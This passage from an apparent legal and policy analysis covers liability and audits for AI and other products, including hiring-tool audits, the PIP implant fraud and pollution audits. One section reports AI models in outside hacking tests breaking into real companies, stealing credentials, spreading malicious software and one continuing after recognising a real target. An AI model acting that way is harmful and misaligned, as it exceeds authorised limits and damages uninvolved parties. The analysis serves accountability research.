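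A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped some of the people whom product liability leaves out. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposal as it stood in 2023. The directive would have let claimants demand evidence from the provider of a high-risk system, and would have presumed a link between the provider's carelessness and the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. A rejected job applicant who blames a biased hiring system therefore has to rely on national law and existing rules about discrimination and data protection.

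Kretschmer and colleagues think that liability should be the main way of regulating AI, with much less checking in advance. They would divide liability according to who can control the problem. For example, if a country redesigns its licence plates, the developer of a plate-reading system should update it, but the car park that uses the system should guard against fake plates. The developer and deployer of a chatbot that keeps learning from its users should share liability.

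They also want to stop developers from using contracts to shift the duty to correct mistakes to deployers. That would give developers a stronger reason to fix their models than most deployment contracts do. But liability can only compensate victims if a liable party can pay, and in the breast implant case the manufacturer couldn't.

### The PIP fraud

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in the south of France in 1991. The company sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to assess them, and from 1997 PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland's certification allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them throughout the EU.

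PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it filled the implants with an approved medical gel, but for years it filled most of them with a much cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone and the related records before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

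Surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the unapproved silicone at the factory. The regulator took the implants off the market, and PIP went into liquidation that month. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received PIP implants. A British government review found in 2012 that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness. The French government advised some 30,000 women to have theirs removed, and public health insurance paid for the operations.

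A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland took part in that trial as a victim of the fraud. PIP's liability insurer, Allianz, had limited its policy to harm that occurred in France. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that the EU ban on nationality discrimination didn't apply to that limit, so a woman treated in another country couldn't rely on the ban to claim from the insurer.

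### What TÜV Rheinland owed the patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that an unannounced visit or a look at PIP's purchasing records would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

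The EU Court held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) on 16 February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to do whatever was necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that certification is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless notified body must compensate them.

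This part of the ruling makes certifiers different from the financial auditors in *Caparo*, whose audit wasn't meant to protect people buying shares. The certificate is meant to protect patients, whether or not they have read it. But the other part of the ruling limits what a certifier has to do for patients, and a certifier that doesn't look closely is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look harder.

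| Court and date | Claimants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toulon commercial court, November 2013 | About 1,600 women and six distributors | TÜV Rheinland liable; €3,000 for each woman as an advance |
| Aix-en-Provence appeal court, July 2015 | The same case | Overturned; TÜV Rheinland had done its duty |
| Toulon commercial court, January 2017 | About 20,000 women | €3,000 each, or €60 million |
| Germany's Federal Court of Justice, June 2017 | Schmitt, who wanted €40,000 | Nothing |
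| France's Court of Cassation, October 2018 | The 2013 case | The 2015 decision quashed and the case sent to Paris |
| Paris appeal court, May 2021 | About 2,700 women, including 540 from Britain | TÜV Rheinland careless; experts to assess each woman's loss |

Schmitt lost because the German courts found that TÜV Rheinland had no sign of a problem. In France, the argument was largely about how much TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, which anyone who compared the two figures could have seen.

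French and German courts have each issued rulings that favoured certifiers and rulings that favoured patients. The appeal court in Aix took much the same view as the German judges, until France's highest court quashed its decision. In February 2020 the German Federal Court of Justice accepted, in another PIP case, that careless notified bodies can in principle owe damages for harm to patients, and sent the case back to Nuremberg for further findings. Judges in both countries therefore came to accept that a certifier can be liable, but disagreed about how carefully it had to check. A similar dispute over an AI audit could also take a decade, and the people injured might get nothing in the meantime.

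### When the manufacturer can't pay and the certifier can

A certifier can pay part of a bankrupt manufacturer's debts, but it can't guarantee all of them. TÜV Rheinland could afford the French awards, since the €60 million judgment of 2017 was about 3% of its annual revenue of about €2 billion. Paying €3,000 to each of the 300,000 women would have taken €900 million, and paying each the €40,000 that Schmitt wanted would have taken €12 billion, or six years' revenue.

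Suppose the maker of an AI system that sets insulin doses goes bankrupt owing injured patients €200 million. Its remaining assets are worth €20 million, and its notified body has €50 million of insurance. If a court finds the notified body careless, the patients can recover €70 million and bear the other €130 million themselves. Otherwise, they can recover only €20 million.

The threat of having to pay damages could also make certifiers more careful. But a certifier that can't pay for the whole harm has too little reason to prevent it, as is the case with financial auditors and IVOs.

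The PIP lawsuits are weak evidence that liability has this effect. Notified bodies started making unannounced visits, but the Commission had recommended them in September 2013, two months before the first Toulon judgment. A regulation adopted in 2017 required notified bodies to make such visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Regulation therefore explains the change at least as well as the court cases do. The stricter rules also contributed to a shortage of notified bodies, and in 2023 the EU had to give device makers several more years to get new certificates.

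Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but not unannounced ones. Makers of medical devices that contain AI will still get unannounced visits, because the device rules continue to apply to them. A maker of facial recognition software that hired a notified body could know the date of every inspection in advance, as PIP did. It could also hide what it was doing more easily than PIP did, by showing the inspectors one version of the software and selling another.

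Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. None of the American laws and bills described so far requires auditors to be insured. But Article 31 sets no minimum amount, and the insurer pays only if a court holds the notified body liable under national law. The Product Liability Directive doesn't make certifiers liable. The insurance requirement also doesn't apply to the outside evaluators who test general-purpose models under the code of practice.

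The AI Act doesn't require providers to carry insurance, although they will usually bear the most liability. Since the PIP scandal, makers of medical devices have had to arrange enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. Other providers of high-risk AI have no such duty under EU law. The Product Liability Directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up funds to compensate people harmed by the products of insolvent companies. Nuclear law has dealt with the problem of insolvency more fully.

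If the supplier of the gas company's assistant went bankrupt, the injured woman would have no certifier to sue, because the supplier had assessed the system itself. She could still claim against the company that trained the model if the defect was in the model, or sue the gas company under national law for leaving the assistant unsupervised. If the fault lay only in the supplier's software and the gas company had followed the supplier's instructions, she might have nobody to sue.

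## New York City's hiring-tool audits: what reaches deployers and users

New York City's law on hiring tools shows what happens when the deployer, here the employer, has to arrange the audit. The EU's AI Act will instead leave the assessment to the tool's provider. Under Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, employers can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The tools are ordinary software that scores or ranks job applicants, not frontier models. But according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it has a longer record than the audit rules for frontier AI.

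### The employer's audit of the vendor's software

The employer must hire the auditor, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Most employers rent these tools from a software company (the vendor), which trains and maintains the model. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says a vendor isn't responsible for auditing its own tool, according to Gibson Dunn (2023). One practical reason, according to Wright and colleagues, is that a city can regulate the employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

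This leaves the employer responsible for an audit that it can't easily supply with evidence, because neither it nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The city's rules don't settle how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An employer new to a tool may be able to rely on an audit the vendor commissioned, based on other employers' applicants. Once it has enough data of its own, it can no longer rely on other employers' data alone, according to Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm (2023) in *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law*.

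The published audit results include impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Federal agencies have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group.

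Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking others. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it wouldn't detect a tool that rejected everyone over 50. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that the published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

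An employer that violates Local Law 144 faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Rejected applicants can't sue under that law, but they can sue under federal, state and city discrimination law. Mufson and colleagues note that, according to the city, complying with Local Law 144 doesn't protect employers from such claims. So the audit doesn't change the employer's liability for discrimination, as in Illinois, and can help applicants mainly by giving them evidence or by getting employers to use fairer tools.

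### Few audits, and almost all of them favourable

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might spend. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

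These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool at all, and others may have emailed their notices only to people who applied, which the students never did themselves. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. But the main difficulty is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

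The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't see how much weight an employer's recruiters give the score, so someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or never had to follow it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

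Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could prompt a discrimination suit, which can cost much more. The Illinois law gives developers the same incentive not to know about a bad result, or at least not to disclose it. No federal agency has offered a safe harbour to employers that publish.

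Nearly all the published results were favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. For a companion study, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Some in the audit industry said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but removed it before the students began their search.

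The interviews suggest that employers are hiding bad audits, but not how many. Auditors see only their own clients, and they benefit if people believe that hiring tools need more auditing. The favourable ratios might also mean that careful employers were the first to comply, or that vendors had adjusted their tools to stay above 0.8. Such adjustments would benefit applicants, but nobody can distinguish this explanation from the others without seeing the unpublished audits.

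Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. An applicant rejected in 2023 who sued in 2025 might then have to request the relevant audit in discovery, which would require knowing that it had existed.

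Favourable ratios can also depend on who is missing from the data. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 30 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate was 45 out of 130, or about 35%, and the ratio was 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues show that such missing data could often put the audited tools' ratios below four-fifths.

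### What the Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one. The 17 are only possible violations because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

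Relying on complaints to enforce the law works badly because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. An employer that ignored the whole law was therefore less likely to get caught than one that published an incomplete audit.

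Some employers stopped using the tools rather than audit them. One told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used its tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same even without enforcement. This helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to measure that. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

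### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

New York made employers responsible for the audit, but a plaintiff in a California lawsuit has tried to hold a vendor liable for the harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

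Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, but also "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that argument proceed, because his complaint described software that recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. In the surviving claims, Mobley alleges disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged some groups whether or not anyone intended it.

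The judge also limited this liability, saying that the maker of a spreadsheet program isn't liable when an employer uses the program to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty. Chang, who supports the agent theory, thinks liability should depend on how much of the decision the employer has handed over. He would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters formally review the software's recommendations but almost never reject them. He wouldn't treat a company the same way if it publishes a model that an employer downloads and runs itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to that company. A developer that only licenses a general-purpose model to a hiring vendor could make a similar argument.

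In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent far larger groups alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They argued that individual suits were unrealistic because the case was so expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

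Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says each customer sets up the software differently, so one trial couldn't answer the question for everyone. It also says that it tests its products for bias. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that the judge will hold a hearing on the larger groups in March. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

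Who pays the damages affects repairs as well as compensation, because the vendor is often the only company that can repair the model. Suppose a biased tool exposes 100 employers to expected damages of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total, and the vendor could fix it for $3 million. If the employers pay all the damages, none of them would spend $3 million to save $100,000. Each would pay an extra $30,000 for a repaired tool, but only if it could verify the repair. A thorough audit could show whether the tool was still biased, but the audits that New York requires often can't. If the vendor had to pay half the damages, the $3 million repair would save it $5 million in damages, even if its customers never learned about the bias.

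Making the vendor liable doesn't release the employer. Applicants could sue either company or both, which helps them if one can't pay. California moved in the same direction in October 2025 with regulations that treat someone as an employer's agent if they use an automated system to do work the employer traditionally does.

The agent theory and New York's audit duty both depend on how much the software decides. An employer avoids the audit by maintaining that its recruiters don't give the score more weight than anything else, and Workday defends itself by saying its customers make the decisions. If both are right, the employer faces the discrimination claims alone and nobody has to audit the tool. If recruiters just follow the score, the employer needed an audit and the vendor may be liable.

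### What contracts can move

Workday and its customers can still decide by contract which of them ultimately pays. Chang says Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers, and he considers this the proper way to divide the loss after a court has awarded the applicant compensation. But if the 100 employers in the example promised to reimburse the vendor for any damages, the vendor would lose its financial incentive to repair the tool. If the vendor instead indemnified the employers, it would bear the whole $10 million and have the strongest reason to do so. According to SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the ruling that Workday may be liable as an agent raises the risk of disputes over indemnities.

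Frontier developers use similar contracts. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally capped each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Their consumer terms capped recovery at the greater of $100 and what the consumer had paid in the previous 12 months at OpenAI or six months at Anthropic. Both companies disclaimed any warranty that the model's answers would be accurate. They promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but made no similar general promise for claims by people the model injured. Customers had to cover certain claims arising from their own use.

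Usage policies can reduce risk as well as shift it. OpenAI's 2025 policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment, credit or medical care without human review. Anthropic's required a qualified professional to check some consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, healthcare and hiring. Following such a rule may help a deployer catch errors, while ignoring it breaches the deployer's contract, which helps the developer blame the deployer for the harm and may trigger the indemnity. A developer can write the rule at almost no cost and without checking whether anyone follows it.

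None of these terms can take away a bystander's claim. A liability cap works because the customer agreed to it in return for the service, and one person can't give up another's right to sue. In the opening example, a payments firm's assistant emptied a stranger's account. Suppose she lost $400,000, the law lets her recover this kind of loss, and a court finds the developer and the payments firm equally to blame. The payments firm had paid the developer $60,000 in the past year. In a state where she can collect the whole amount from either company, the contract changes only how much each company ultimately pays.

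| Contract between the two companies | Developer pays | Payments firm pays | Bystander receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at $60,000; bystander collects from the payments firm | $60,000 | $340,000 | $400,000 |
| Payments firm indemnifies the developer | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Same indemnity, but the payments firm is bankrupt | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

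The last row shows why a large developer can't fully protect itself with an indemnity from a small customer. In a state where each company owes only its own share, the bystander would bear half the loss in that row, because the bankrupt firm's $200,000 would go unpaid.

The customer who gave the assistant its instructions is in a weaker position than the stranger, because he probably accepted terms limiting what he can recover. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such limits, especially for serious carelessness or physical injury. A job applicant usually isn't a party to the contract between the vendor and the employer, so an indemnity in that contract can't defeat his discrimination claim. He may have accepted separate terms when he created an account, and a court would have to decide what those cover.

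### The RISE Act: moving the loss to professionals by statute

A legislature can bar claims that a contract can't. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed this in June 2025 in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers use them to serve clients. The professionals would remain liable for their own work. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

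To qualify under the bill as introduced, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how the system was trained and tested, and a model specification, which sets out how it is supposed to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the system's known limitations and failures, and keep the documents current. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. Nobody outside the company would have to check the documents or the system. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud, but not if it was only careless.

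Suppose a doctor follows an AI system's advice and gives a patient the wrong dose, causing $3 million of harm. A court would find the developer 70% responsible for a fault it should have caught and the doctor 30% responsible for not checking, but the developer is immune from liability. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient would lose the developer's $2.1 million. In a state where the doctor owed the whole loss, he would have to pay the developer's share too, as far as his insurance and savings allowed. If the doctor had taken every reasonable precaution, the patient would recover nothing from either.

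The case for the bill is that a professional knows the client, can question the system's advice and usually has malpractice insurance. Under a similar rule in American drug law, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn patients by properly warning their doctors. But that rule doesn't generally excuse a manufacturer that made the drug carelessly, and a federal agency has to approve new drugs before they go on sale. A doctor can check a dose the system suggests against a textbook, but can't tell from a model card how often the system will suggest a wrong one.

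Professionals might still be more careful if they learned from the documents where the system fails. But the developer would have less reason to fix those failures, because it would no longer pay for the harm they caused once it had disclosed them. Malpractice insurers could restore some of that incentive by charging higher premiums to doctors who use a system that no outsider has audited.

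## The 2026 breaches during outside testing: when the check causes the harm

A weak audit usually does harm by missing something, but testing a live model can also hurt people directly, because the tester gives a powerful system dangerous tasks before anyone knows what it will do. Starting in April 2026, AI models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests run with Irregular, a security-testing firm. The companies that were broken into hadn't agreed to take part, and at least two didn't know about the break-in until a developer told them.

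### What the developers and Irregular admitted

The four developers disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks. Irregular later confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Developer | Made public in 2026 | What its models entered | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
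| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | The model mistook real systems for authorised targets |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed account. Anthropic started checking its old tests after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in a separate incident. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the test machines were online.

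The worst breach exposed login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further in. The third breach ended when the model concluded that its target was real. Anthropic said it was working with two of the organisations to repair the damage and was still trying to reach the third, but it didn't mention paying anyone.

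A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company's contractor, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Google said its Gemini model had stopped in all three cases and caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google hasn't named the companies, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this.

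In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, Irregular admitted two errors. Internet access was "unintentionally made available", and the name of a fictional target matched a real web domain through "human oversight". Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were notified and is still working "to address any impact", but it doesn't mention compensation either.

The number of companies breached isn't public. The developers' figures add up to eight, but Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same domain, so some companies may have been counted more than once. There may also be other victims. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected more clients, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. By then it had told Google about the Gemini breaches, according to Qazinform's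 *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google thought it didn't need to tell the public because the model had stopped, and it confirmed the breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

Anthropic found that only six of 141,006 test runs had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. But Irregular says testing a model before release typically takes at least thousands of simulations. If every run carried the same independent risk, 5,000 runs would have roughly a one-in-five chance of causing at least one breach. In practice, the risk is concentrated in badly configured tests, as four of the six runs used the same scenario.

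### Who would owe the companies that were entered

These facts closely match Van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical, in which a worm escapes from a test and damages millions of machines. A court would probably find that both the developer and the tester owed a duty of care, because they set models to attack targets with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off, and it is foreseeable that such a model might attack the wrong target.

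The tester is easier to sue here than an auditor who signs a careless report, because a company that a model broke into doesn't have to show that it relied on a report. The company is complaining about what the tester did, which is closer to dangerous physical force than to careless words in the distinction Cardozo drew.

There is also good evidence of carelessness. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. These precautions look cheap compared with the risk, as the radio receiver did in the tugboat case. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove carelessness, but they may well allow an admission about what was missing before the accident.

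Each company's error contributed to the harm. The models wouldn't have reached real systems if the test machines had been offline, and Anthropic thinks a prompt that accurately described internet access might have changed its models' behavior. The defendants could answer that the victims had weak security. Irregular says the domain in its scenario lacked several common protections. Weak security might reduce a negligence award in most states, but it is unlikely to defeat the claim.

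If several developers' models entered the same company's systems, the company may struggle to show which developer's model caused which costs, particularly since the developers and Irregular hold the test records. Irregular was involved in every breach, so it would be an obvious defendant. It raised $80 million in September 2025, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). That would probably cover claims of this size, if Irregular still has most of the money.

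A developer might argue that its contractor made the mistake. Companies generally aren't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness unless they chose or supervised the contractor badly or the work was unusually dangerous. Meta's statement fits this defence better than Anthropic's, in which Anthropic admits that both sides missed safeguards. Even so, Meta supplied the model and would have to explain how it had supervised the test.

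The biggest obstacle to recovering damages is that the loss may be purely economic. Suppose one of the companies spent $300,000 on investigators, new credentials and letters to its customers, but none of its equipment broke. Courts tend to leave such losses to contract law, and this company has no contract with the developer or the tester. It might recover nothing even if it proved that both were careless.

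Anti-hacking laws make such costs easier to recover. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the Act requires intentional access, and California's equivalent requires knowing access. No developer has said that any employee knew the targets were real while the tests were running. One of Anthropic's models identified a target as real and continued anyway, but it isn't settled whether a court would treat that as Anthropic's knowledge.

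A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't remove the need to prove intent or knowledge where a statute requires it. On the published facts, both the developer and the tester could be liable, but there is a real chance neither would have to pay.

### What the testing contract would decide

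None of the contracts between Irregular and the four developers is public, so outsiders can't tell whether a liability cap or an indemnity determines which company ultimately pays, or whether Irregular had to carry insurance.

A good contract would specify who checks the internet connection, watches the tests and stops them if something goes wrong. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the machines were online, which suggests that their arrangements left at least the first of these responsibilities unclear.

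When several developers share a test environment, the case for making the tester responsible is much the same as for the hiring-tool vendor. Checking the internet connection may be worth the cost to the developers as a group, but not to any single developer that bears only part of the loss. If outsiders bear the whole loss, nobody has a financial reason to check it.

### Lawsuits and investigations so far

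By early December 2026, none of the companies whose systems were breached during Irregular's tests had announced a lawsuit or a settlement. They may have settled privately, or decided that a suit would cost more than the breach did. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators.

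The most closely related lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the suit alleges OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and that Hugging Face isn't a party. LASST says the breach harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

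Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the developers can't reliably control their systems and asks the court to intervene. The plaintiffs didn't sue Irregular. Both suits use California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs can get court orders and the return of money, but not damages. If the nonprofits win, developers may have to test more carefully, but these cases won't compensate the companies whose systems the models entered.

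The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for records, including records of security failures, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The commission hasn't announced any penalty over the Irregular tests. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause.

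### How the audit laws would treat a breach like these

The yearly audit in Illinois creates little danger of this kind. The auditor doesn't have to run a model, so the most likely accident is a leak of confidential documents. The audit could also make live tests safer. If a developer promised in its framework to keep dangerous tests offline, the auditor would have to check that the developer had done so.

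The FRONTIER Act would probably lead to more live testing, because its licensed auditors (IVOs) would have to judge the safeguards themselves. The bill's immunity covers only catastrophes, so victims of a breach as small as the 2026 ones could sue the IVO under ordinary state law.

If a model escaped from an IVO's own test and did $1.5 billion of damage, the immunity would probably apply. The argument that the developer should pay because it controls the model is much weaker if the disaster began on the auditor's machines.

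California's new rules for auditors deal mainly with independence and reporting, and a hacking test may not count as an audit under them. The EU's Product Liability Directive wouldn't help the companies either, since only individuals can claim under it.

Auditors should still test models directly, because documents can't show how well a model hacks, and a developer needs to know that before it decides what safeguards to build. Irregular says that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It has an interest in defending its methods, but the point is plausible. Making testers liable would give them a reason to use that access only when the extra realism is worth the risk, though a nervous tester might cut it off even when the test needs it.

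### Who is now responsible for containment

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a breach. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about engineering rather than an admission of legal liability. It promised wider monitoring, stricter vendor checks, and an outside review, which it was discussing with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and reorganised. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

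Irregular plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and to recheck fictional names before every run. It is also expanding its manual review of what models do, and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the plan has no dates, no named people in charge and no way for outsiders to verify improvements. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had incidents in its own tests, reported how many there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

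Irregular doesn't seem to have lost much business over the bad publicity. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told the Israeli newspaper Globes, in an interview reposted by Simplify, that the publicity had done no damage and that work with the leading laboratories had deepened. He has every reason to say so, but the developers have few experienced testers to choose from, and they may prefer a firm that has already found and fixed this fault to one that hasn't looked for it. If customers won't leave after a breach, the pressure to contain the next test has to come from contracts, regulators or the people who were harmed.

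## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that needs repeat business from a company has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In a randomly chosen half of the factories, they changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditor. Because the other half kept the old arrangement, the experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of one industry before and after a scandal.

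### What auditors reported when factories hired them

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required heavily polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly outside audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and recommends improvements. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor.

The scheme's written rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. They couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that skipped its audit risked closure.

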